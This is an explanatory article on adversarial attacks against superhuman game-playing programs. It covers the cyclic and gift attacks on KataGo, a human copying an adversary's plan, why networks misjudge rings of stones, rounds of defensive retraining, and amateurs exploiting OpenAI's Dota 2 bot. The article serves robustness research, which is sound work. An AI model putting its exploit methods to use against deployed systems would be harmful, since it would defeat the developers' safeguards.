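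To beat KataGo when it used search, the adversary needed traps in which KataGo made the losing mistake longer before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by an earlier version of the adversary, with KataGo using 1,600 visits, and 25 wins by the final version, with KataGo using ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier version and 8.4 for the final one.

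This is like the horizon effect in older chess programs. KataGo's network misjudges the ring, and the search corrects the error only if it reaches far enough towards the capture. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing mistake with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. The final adversary's traps were harder for the search to solve. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

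The adversary didn't need to look far ahead. It played best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and searching more did not help, which is encouraging for a human who hopes to copy it.

Training the final adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics card, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. A version trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The final adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but the later games took a lot of computing because KataGo searched so many positions per move. The earlier cost estimate for Stockfish is also based on a million games, though a chess adversary might need far more.

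### A cyclic attack from start to capture

Pelrine analyses a typical win on the project page *Game analysis*. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary, trained for 498 million steps, played White.

The adversary played poorly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would also have had a large advantage. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it often didn't respond to moves there.

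On move 74, the adversary started using its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's stones in the top left. Over the next hundred or so moves, KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small white group, while more white stones gradually surrounded the ring from outside.

KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189 and still won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone with only a few months' experience might have found one of the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere and could no longer prevent the capture. The game continued for another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

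In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident.

In another game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth. KataGo had White this time, with 4,096 visits and no patch:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning |
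|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The swings happened during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns capturing a single stone at the same spot. The rules forbid retaking immediately, so each player has to make a threat elsewhere first. The adversary captured the ring on move 273 and won by 140.5 points.

In all ten of the adversary's losses that Pelrine examined, it had built a ring or come within one stone of building one. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let KataGo rescue it, partly because its search did not predict that KataGo would detect the threat. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the ring to another group, often with moves that would have been natural even if it had not detected the threat.

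### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is mainly convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

Suppose each stone tells its western neighbour how many liberties lie to the east, and its eastern neighbour how many lie to the west. Number the stones from west to east, and let ℓᵢ be the number of new liberties that stone i contributes. After t layers, the count that reaches stone i from the east is

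eᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ₊₁ + eᵢ₊₁(t − 1), with eᵢ(0) = 0

In a straight row, this count stops growing once it includes the last stone. Adding the counts from both sides to a stone's own liberties then gives the correct total, L. For example, if four stones contribute one liberty each, the second stone from the west receives 1 from the west and 2 from the east, which makes 4 with its own liberty.

A ring has no last stone, so the counts keep going round. If the ring has n stones, each stone receives a count of L from both directions after n layers, and its total is

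L + L + ℓᵢ

A ring with five liberties would appear to have at least ten, and at least 20 after another circuit. A player who thinks the ring has that many liberties sees no reason to defend it.

The same error with eyes could be even more damaging. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu notes that groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them. If the network counted one eye twice, it would treat the ring as permanently safe. A high liberty count is a less reliable sign of safety, since a group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and every group around it is alive. KataGo also receives some liberty counts as input, which is another reason to suspect that the problem isn't only a literal miscount of liberties.

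The network could in principle learn to keep track of which stones it has already counted, but that is more complicated, and its training has rarely required it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common, and the network can recognise them with only a few layers.

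Wu tested part of this explanation by editing positions. KataGo incorrectly evaluated positions in which a ring of stones surrounded an enemy group. When Wu changed the surrounding stones so that they no longer formed a closed loop but still trapped the group, KataGo evaluated the position correctly. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

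Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position from a real game, they changed the colour of one stone to break the ring. This altered the score by at most one point and didn't change which groups were alive or which moves were best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In one layer of the network, a few of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) changed across the whole board when the ring broke. The same channels changed in two other pairs of positions. When the researchers moved a stone in a ring that was already broken, these channels didn't change across the whole board.

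These edits are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but they don't show that the network passes counts in the way Wu describes. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that the error comes from a convolutional network trained on too few examples of rings. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that people are still not entirely sure of the cause. *Vision transformer* reports that researchers have since found the same weakness in a Go program with a transformer, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause.

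That result matters for chess because Leela also uses a transformer, so we can't assume its architecture protects it from similar weaknesses. The cyclic attack has no obvious chess equivalent, since it needs a large ring of stones and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. But a chess network could have learned other shortcuts that fail in positions that rarely arise in self-play.

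### Weak players beat the adversary

Wang, a Go novice, played the final cyclic adversary twice and won both games. *Human games* gives the margins as 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. Wang also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games.

The team then let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. So KataGo beats the best professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

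Elo ratings cannot describe this kind of cycle. The team estimated KataGo's rating at about 4500 with 512 visits, when the top human's was 3845. The adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time at the higher setting of 4,096 visits, so its rating should be at least 620 points higher than KataGo's, or above 5100. Yet it loses to people who would have essentially no chance against any professional.

The test wasn't entirely fair to the adversary, because its search modeled its human opponents as if they would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo. The cycle also shows that this adversary won by exploiting a specific weakness and not by playing better Go, a question that DeepMind's Go result left open. A good amateur who learned the plan would already play the rest of the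 game much better than the adversary.

### Zero-shot transfer to other Go programs

Without further training, the adversary also played two other superhuman Go programs, Leela Zero (not the chess engine Leela) and ELF OpenGo. According to *Transfer*, Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF had 80,000. An earlier, weaker ELF network had consistently beaten several of the world's top 30 players with 80,000 visits per move.

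The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). Wang notes that someone who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 players. The adversary loses to novices, so even a few wins with the cyclic attack are evidence of a shared weakness. But the strategy lost about 19 games out of 20, so it is not a reliable way to beat either program.

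Despite the adversary's low win rates against them, Leela Zero and ELF badly misjudged some test positions with rings that Wu gave them, as did KataGo and a third program, MiniGo. Wu suggests that programs prefer different moves earlier in the game, which can make the ring easier or harder to build. The adversary had also learned to steer only KataGo, and its search kept predicting KataGo's replies when it played the others.

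Similarly, at about 220 million training steps, the adversary's win rate rose against KataGo's strongest network playing without search but began to fall against a much earlier and weaker one. Pelrine thinks the early network made more unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the group, even though the network was no better at recognizing the danger.

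In chess, an attack on Leela could therefore fail against Stockfish even if both engines misjudged the same positions, because Stockfish might never enter them. A human can adjust when an opponent replies differently. Pelrine later beat the Go program Leela Zero with the cyclic attack after studying the adversary's games against KataGo.

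## A human who learned to beat KataGo by studying the adversary

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team behind the cyclic attack, learned it from the adversary's game records and then beat KataGo without computer help during play. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* dates this to 2022. Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates this as about as strong as an international master in chess, and definitely not professional level.

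### Pelrine's results

The team published these results:

| Opponent | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won the one published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won the one published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005 | No handicap | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Program starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | Won with each handicap |
| A transformer-based Go program | 65,536 visits | Won the one published game |

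Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005 are the best evidence that the method is reliable. JBXKata005 was a custom version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS, a public Go server, and it was the strongest program available there at the time. In the one loss, according to *Human games*, Pelrine captured the ring as planned but the program had enough points elsewhere to win, so the attack itself worked in all 15 games. At the 95% confidence level, this record supports a true win rate of about 72% or more, as long as Pelrine didn't decide when to stop by looking at the score. Six wins in nine games against Leela Zero support a rate of only about 34% or more.

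The games at 100,000 visits show that the method can work against a search far deeper than KataGo needs to be superhuman, but they don't show how often it works. KataGo also played its game with a newer network than the one the adversary had trained against. Wu had trained the newer network for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as the old one.

Pelrine beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra moves that the weaker player gets at the start of the game. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or computer, virtually every time.

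The best humans normally need a handicap against KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, starting each game with two stones. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relays South Korean press reports, adds that most observers had thought even one win would be a success. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin played ordinary good Go, avoiding fights and holding on to territory. Pelrine and Shin faced different versions of KataGo, so the comparison is rough, but Pelrine won after giving the program nine stones, while Shin, a much stronger player, received two and won narrowly.

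The team later built the transformer-based program to find out whether the weakness depended on KataGo's type of network. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that at 32,768 visits, half the number it used against Pelrine, this program was about as strong as the best professionals. Pelrine began that game with a shape that the adversary had already used in some of its wins over the program.

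### What Pelrine copied

Pelrine copied the adversary's plan but not its moves. Wang and colleagues describe the plan in three steps. The human first places a small group where the program will surround it, so that the program's stones form a ring. The human then surrounds the ring from outside, and finally secures its capture before the program detects the danger. Throughout the game, the human must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

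The win over KataGo with 100,000 visits followed this plan. Pelrine played White and had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring. He had enclosed the ring by move 122. By move 210, none of Black's stones in that part of the board could escape, and KataGo resigned.

Move 95 shows how a human can steer a much stronger opponent. Pelrine didn't need KataGo to play a bad move there, because a good move also completed the ring. KataGo made the losing mistake later, when it failed to protect the ring.

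*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises other players to use the same plan. They should build a small group inside the program's territory with barely enough room to live, or start later from stones that already look dead. The outer stones only have to cut the ring off from the rest of the board, so they don't need to live on their own. Players should then start filling the ring's liberties, even if they count themselves behind in the race. The program will often play elsewhere, and players can ignore many of its threats.

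A good player would reject some of this advice in a normal game. A player who counts liberties and sees that the race is lost would usually stop pursuing it, because a strong opponent would defend in time. Pelrine learned from the adversary's games that KataGo often fails to defend in time.

Pelrine did not copy the rest of the adversary's play. The adversary opens badly and loses to novices. When its attack fails, it has usually given up almost the whole board. Pelrine already knew how to open a game, defend territory and keep groups connected.

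Pelrine also considered when the program would detect the danger. Against the transformer-based program, he gave the groups surrounding the ring plenty of liberties. The ring then couldn't escape at the last moment by capturing one of them, so the program had to defend much earlier, when a search only a few moves deeper would not reveal the danger. Its position was lost after move 208, but it didn't resign until move 244. In one game against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties when it could no longer be saved, and he captured it nearly 40 moves later.

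Pelrine still took risks when he needed to. After move 95 of the Leela Zero game, he chose to surround the ring instead of making a safer connection. He succeeded, but after move 156 Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the groups around it. It didn't, and resigned on move 199.

### Why human play seems to transfer better

The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, with up to 40,000 visits per move. Pelrine won two-thirds of his at 4,096 visits, and also won at 100,000. The gap is large, but the settings differ, so these figures don't measure exactly how much better he did.

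An experienced Go player who had watched both the adversary and its human imitators suggested a reason. The adversary has practised against a small set of KataGo networks and has learned which moves they tend to play. It can therefore leave a ring several ways to escape, as long as those networks rarely choose them. Another program that misjudges the ring just as badly may still play an escaping move by accident.

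Some invented numbers illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose the adversary leaves 20 escape routes open during a game, and KataGo has a 0.1% chance of taking each one. The attack succeeds in 0.999^20, or 98%, of games. If a different program has a 10% chance of taking each route, the attack succeeds in only 0.9^20, or 12%. A human who leaves five routes open, each with a 2% chance of an accidental escape, succeeds in 90% of games against either program, which is slightly worse than the adversary does against KataGo but far better than it does against the other program.

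The same observer also noticed that after reaching a winning position, the adversary often blunders it away several times before capturing the ring. KataGo seldom punishes these mistakes, so the adversary never learns to avoid them. Human players, by contrast, almost always remove the opponent's remaining chances as soon as they are winning.

Humans are worse than the adversary at the earlier stage, when the program can still ruin the plan. Most have practiced preventing accidental escapes far less than the adversary has. But as they improve, they tend to look for ways of building the ring that work whatever the opponent prefers. This is one person's impression from watching games, and nobody seems to have tested it by having several people play the attack against several programs.

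The human attack also needs very little information about the program it targets. Wang and colleagues point out that Pelrine didn't have the program's weights, its policy outputs, or many of its games to study. Someone could therefore learn an attack from games against a publicly available program and then try it on a private one.

### How other players have fared

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, Mezha.Media reported. But Pelrine was an expert who had already spent a long time analysing the adversary's games.

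Less experienced players had mixed results. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player summarised the plan as surrounding KataGo's ring from inside and outside, but said getting KataGo to build the ring was "another question". A second player captured a large KataGo group but still lost the game because they had neglected the rest of the board. Someone else posted a win against KataGo with 50 visits per move, which is below the level at which Wang and colleagues consider it superhuman. The first reply to that post, in the same thread, asked whether the winner had tried more visits.

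That winner may have been an ordinary player. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread that RobertJasiek started on another Go forum, one participant mentions a successful attempt from the first thread by a player ranked 5 kyu. Kyu ranks count down as players improve, and dan ranks begin above 1 kyu, so a 5-kyu player is much weaker than Pelrine, who was about 6 dan. A single win at 50 visits shows that a middling amateur can carry out the plan at least once, but not that one could do so repeatedly against a superhuman program.

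Skilled players outside the team have repeated the result against much stronger opposition. Wang and colleagues report that humans have used the attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Sai, Leela Zero and FineArt, a Chinese program. FAR AI says Golaxy, another Chinese program, is also vulnerable. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the team said that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it nine handicap stones.

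These reports don't include the number of failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how often the attack works for anyone but Pelrine. But they show that the attack doesn't depend on his personal style or on one program.

### Did the human beat KataGo, or did the computer?

Several news reports gave the computer much of the credit. Engadget's headline was *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* joked that people don't stand a chance alone but might win if they "closely obey" a machine's orders.

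A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* made a more careful version of this argument. The commenter said that a training process had found the strategy, using a sizeable fraction of the computing that went into KataGo, and that a human had then carried it out. They compared this to someone playing a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, then using it to beat the real Carlsen. The commenter doubted that such a person would deserve the credit.

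The post's author saw no basic difference between this and ordinary preparation. Chess players study their opponents' games with engines, and nobody says the engine won when a player uses a refutation it found. The same is true of a line from a friend or an opening book. The author also argued that nobody could memorise all the variations needed to beat Carlsen, so the computer would have to provide something compressed that applies in many positions, which we would call a strategy if a human coach had taught it.

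The author accepted that if a computer discovered two particular opening moves that would give Carlsen a stroke, playing them wouldn't count as beating him at chess. The author cared about how simple the trick was, not how strong the trainer had been.

The better argument is that Pelrine's win counts as a human beating an engine, because he chose every move himself and the usual rules of chess and Go allow computer preparation before a game. But the critics are right that the search was essential to the discovery. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it. Wu recalled in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that people had found the misjudged rings in about 2020 or 2021, when Wu tested several programs on them. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

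People who knew about the misjudged positions evidently didn't know how to reach them against an opponent that was also choosing moves. The adversary's games showed how to do this. A chess player who finds a position that Stockfish misjudges would also need a way to reach it in a game against Stockfish.

### A victim that doesn't remember

Some people took Pelrine's success as a sign that programs like KataGo lack something that human experts have. One participant in an online discussion argued that a Go professional might fall for a strange trick once but probably not twice. The professional would remember the loss, and others would hear about it. KataGo's network doesn't change until someone retrains it.

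Others replied that nobody has ever attacked a human in the same way. An adversary can play the same frozen network a million times and get its evaluation of any position. To do this to a professional, we would have to erase their memory after every game. One participant imagined a program that travels back in time after each game to play the same professional again. Such a program might find a blind spot that the professional never noticed. The person who made the original argument conceded this was possible.

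Nobody can run that experiment, so Pelrine's games don't settle whether humans have comparable weaknesses, but they show how much it helps the attacker when the victim doesn't learn between games. JBXKata005 lost 14 games to the same plan, and a human would probably have started to defend against it after the first few.

A record of lost games might not have stopped KataGo from losing again. The chess engine Crafty avoided repeating losses by storing bad openings and individual positions, but Pelrine could build the ring in another part of the Go board, where none of the stored positions would occur. KataGo would have to learn that rings are dangerous wherever they appear, which requires changing its network.

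### What made the strategy possible to copy

Pelrine could describe the weakness in a sentence: KataGo doesn't protect large rings. A player can recognise a ring by looking at the board, without calculating. Early in its training, the adversary also beat an old KataGo network, but Pelrine found no consistent plan in those games, so nobody could have learned much from them. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post's author described how the final attack might have been equally useless to humans. The adversary could have won through a series of reasonable-looking moves that KataGo happened to answer badly, without following a plan a person could identify.

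KataGo's own moves also helped the attack for a long time. In the 100,000-visit game, building and surrounding the ring took about 85 moves after the inner group was complete. KataGo usually rates its position as easily winning during this stage, so it has little reason to defend, and its natural moves often help to complete the ring. A human therefore didn't need to know exactly how to provoke one unusual mistake after another.

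The attack can also work despite human errors. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 141, but the encirclement had numerous defects. JBXKata005 could easily have made a living group inside or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned on move 227. The attack can continue even after the attacker loses the inner group. In one of the adversary's games against the transformer-based program, the program captured that group on move 255, but the adversary put new stones in the empty space and captured the whole ring on move 335.

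A successful capture also makes up for many earlier mistakes. Under the usual computer rules, capturing 40 stones and keeping the points they occupied changes the score difference by 80 points, because the opponent loses 40 and the player gains 40. Shin's two handicap stones, by comparison, gave a starting lead of 18.5 points. A human can therefore play worse than KataGo for most of the game and still win, as long as the ring is large enough and the program never defends it.

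## Attempts to repair KataGo

Pelrine's plan depends on KataGo leaving large rings undefended, and in December 2022 Wu began training KataGo to defend them. A human who learns one strategy can keep winning only if that strategy still works after updates like this. Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's repair and two other defences. The original adversary lost almost every game against all three defended programs, at least when they used some search, but a newly trained adversary could still beat each of them.

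### Training on positions from the attack

Large rings seldom occur in self-play, so Wu started some of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions that contained one. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more rings that KataGo misjudged. After two months, Wu reported in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions.

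By May 2023, KataGo's new network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to FAR AI. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this network, and the adversary won 47% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues continued training that adversary against KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received about three times as much of Wu's repair training. The adversary learned a new version of the cyclic attack that won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary had varied more. They suspect that the repair had closed off many ways to win and left only a narrow one.

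In February 2024 Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. The same adversary won only 3% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which surrounded a bigger group and so got KataGo to build a longer ring. This new adversary won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, and it was still improving when they stopped training it.

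### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that don't need a ring. They trained one adversary from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They estimate that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

The adversary's method is called the gift attack. KataGo has a single stone beside one of the adversary's dead groups and adds a second stone next to it, for no good reason. The adversary captures both by playing one stone. KataGo cannot capture that stone in return, because this would restore the board to its position before the gift, and the games use positional superko, which forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary therefore has time to make a second eye, which brings its dead group to life.

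*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones on move 206, when losing them was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. On move 344 the offer let the adversary save a group that should have died. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side on move 366 and lost.

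Wu explained the error in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the order of moves is different and the superko rule doesn't matter. When Wu changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had apparently never learned that the rule could matter there.

The gift attack is easier to stop than the cyclic attack because KataGo only needs to look two or three moves ahead to find the problem. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo has more than about 1,000 visits. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

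### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary, a far larger share than Wu had given to ring positions. It played the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. After nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 rating points weaker than before at 4,096 visits, but still superhuman.

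KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were otherwise poor players.

The last adversary, trained against the final KataGo, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also quote a 90% win rate for it, which must come from a search of fewer than 4,096 visits, because the win rate fell as visits increased.

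An outside attacker would not normally have the intermediate versions of KataGo to practise against. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries only against publicly available networks and the final version. One won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It got KataGo to build a ring with several narrow links, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These links are normally safe because, if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. Near the end, the adversary threatened to cut a link. KataGo connected it, which used up a liberty the ring needed, and the adversary captured the whole ring on its next move.

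The other adversary passed on its first few turns before building a ring. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training* offers only guesses about why passing helped. When the adversary had Black, its attack also relied on a setting that kept KataGo from answering the first pass with its own, which would have won the game immediately on White's bonus points.

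When KataGo used 512 visits, these adversaries searched slightly more than it did, using 600. To check whether this explained their wins, Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search to 64 visits. These two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games, so they weren't winning by searching more.

In the same discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu suggested a reason why training against one ring doesn't protect KataGo from the next. Rings differ in size, in the number and type of their eyes, in how many liberties they have, and in whether the group inside is alive. They may also be in a capturing race with a group outside, or involve a ko. Even ten such features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations. An adversary usually finds one or two that work and gains nothing by finding more, so KataGo's training covers only those.

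### Replacing the convolutional network

As their third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested the transformer-based program that Pelrine also beat. A transformer layer can combine information from anywhere on the board, so the program might have avoided the ring error if KataGo's local processing had caused it.

The transformer was trained from scratch by self-play. The original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

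The transformer made the same kind of error as KataGo. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning because of a ring, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 2%. Searching the original position with 2,048 visits also corrected the estimate, to 6.5%.

The new adversary also beat a small convolutional network that the team had trained by a similar method, so its attack wasn't specific to transformers. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

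The transformer also played three games against professionals and lost one after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. Wu had corrected this weakness in KataGo by adding positions from the opening to its training games, but the team hadn't included them in the transformer's training. This kind of repair probably works better for the Flying Dagger because the opening starts the same way each time, whereas a ring can arise in many forms.

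### The cost of a new attack

The table gives the training compute for each adversary in days on one V100 graphics card. The extra training is the compute used after the adversary's starting point, which was usually an older adversary. The last column compares the adversary's total training with that of the program it attacked.

| New attack | Extra training | Total training | Share of victim's training |
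|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic, against KataGo of December 2023 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| Gift, against KataGo of December 2023 | 1,697 | 1,861 | 6% |
| Larger ring, against KataGo of May 2024 | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
| Last adversary of the nine rounds | 1,005 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Ring with narrow links, against the final version | 1,237 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Passing first, against the final version | 211 | 2,434 | 9% |
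| Cyclic, against the transformer | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because the program itself had only 563 days of training.

Someone who already has a good adversary can often adapt it with little extra training. The larger-ring attack took 293 extra days of compute, about 0.7% of what was used to train the May 2024 network, while the original cyclic adversary took 2,223 days.

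But blocking a known attack takes even less training. Over the nine rounds, KataGo trained for 282 days and the adversaries for 5,114, or 18 times as much. So once developers have the winning games, they can quickly block that particular strategy, and the attacker has to search for another. A human who wanted a strategy to keep working would have reason to keep it secret.

### Whether humans can use the newer attacks

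The original adversary's losses show that a human can't expect the details of one attack to keep working after KataGo is updated. The underlying weakness remained, since the new adversaries still won, but a human can exploit it only by finding or copying a new version of the attack.

The cyclic variants differ very little for human players. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could defend against all of them by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. A human attacker can therefore keep the same general plan, but may have to learn which new details make it work.

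Pelrine studied three of the new attacks and tried them against the December 2023 network without computer help during play. He made the gift attack work only when KataGo played without search, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could easily set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. It either played more valuable moves elsewhere or, when there were none, searched the area around the gift more deeply and found the danger. A human has to guess how to balance these conditions, which the adversary can do precisely.

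Using the cyclic attack with the fixed inner shape, Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he won a game at 512 visits. He succeeded by disguising his last threat. His move took away one of the ring's liberties, but it also threatened to cut off and capture a string of stones attached to the ring, which would have been a natural goal in itself. KataGo let him capture the string, then missed its last chance to save the ring. The adversary didn't seem to use this trick, so Pelrine had to come up with it himself.

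He had more success with the larger ring, winning on his third attempt at 4,096 visits. This is much less convincing than his 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005. If a player stops at the first win and it comes in the third game, the 95% lower bound on the true win rate is only about 2%. The game also doesn't show that he could beat the May 2024 network, which had received more repair training. Tseng and colleagues don't report a human win against the KataGo that trained through nine rounds. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of these programs to beat, but it had received no training against rings.

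A strategy that beats one repaired program can sometimes beat another. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without ever having trained against it. The cyclic adversary trained against the December network won only 5% of its games against the final KataGo version from the nine rounds.

### KataGo since 2024

Tseng and colleagues' tests end with the May 2024 network. Wu had begun releasing larger and stronger networks that month, but the team would have had to adapt its software to run them. KataGo's training site added a new network of the larger size in March 2026 and an even bigger one in April, which is now its strongest confidently rated network. KataGo has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that these make fewer errors in complicated fights.

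Neither announcement includes results against an adversary, and a stronger program isn't necessarily harder to exploit. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early in training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it once got wrong. He considers the problem unsolved because the network can still misjudge a large enough ring with an unusual combination of features. A player who repeated Pelrine's original plan against a current network would probably win far less often than he did. A new adversary would probably still find a ring that the network misjudges, but it's unclear how much training it would need or whether a human could copy its strategy.

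## Weaknesses found in programs for other games

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited KataGo's weakness with rings of stones until a program trained to beat it demonstrated the method. In the video game Dota 2, amateurs beat a superhuman program on the day of its public debut, without any adversarial program's games to study.

### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 program

Each Dota 2 player controls a hero, a character who gains abilities and buys items. Waves of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base and attack the towers that guard it. In the one-on-one version, a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or by destroying the first tower.

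OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned by self-play and, according to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), acted directly on its network's output without tree search. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in August 2017 successive versions won 26 of 27 games against six current or former professionals. Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost six games in a row to the newest version and called it unbeatable. But he also won two out of three games against the previous day's version, which had beaten another top player 10–0.

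The program's one loss in those 27 games was to a professional called Pajkatt, who bought a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. Pajkatt lured the program into a fight and then healed. The program usually predicted correctly who would win a fight, but its training had never included an early wand, because OpenAI used a fixed list of item combinations. OpenAI then added this combination to the list.

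People at a Dota tournament played more than 1,000 games against the program, trying to beat it by any means. Dot Esports reports that by the end of the day, non-professionals had won all 50 prizes for beating it. The blogger Irpan (2019) recalls that these players faced an older version than the professionals did.

One successful plan involved hardly any fighting. The player got the program's creeps to follow as soon as they appeared, and did the same with each new wave. Eventually dozens of creeps were chasing the player around the map, and the program's tower fell because those creeps weren't there to defend it. Other players bought two items that made their hero faster than the program's, got a quick kill, and used the early lead to get a second kill. A third plan took more skill, because the player had to land three to five spells in quick succession at the start.

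The creep and item plans are easy to explain, and anyone who heard of them could try them. One prize winner, quoted by htxt (2017), said the general strategy was to take the first tower. We don't know how many games the winners lost before they won. Some tricks failed, such as trying to distract the program with a courier, the creature that carries items to a hero.

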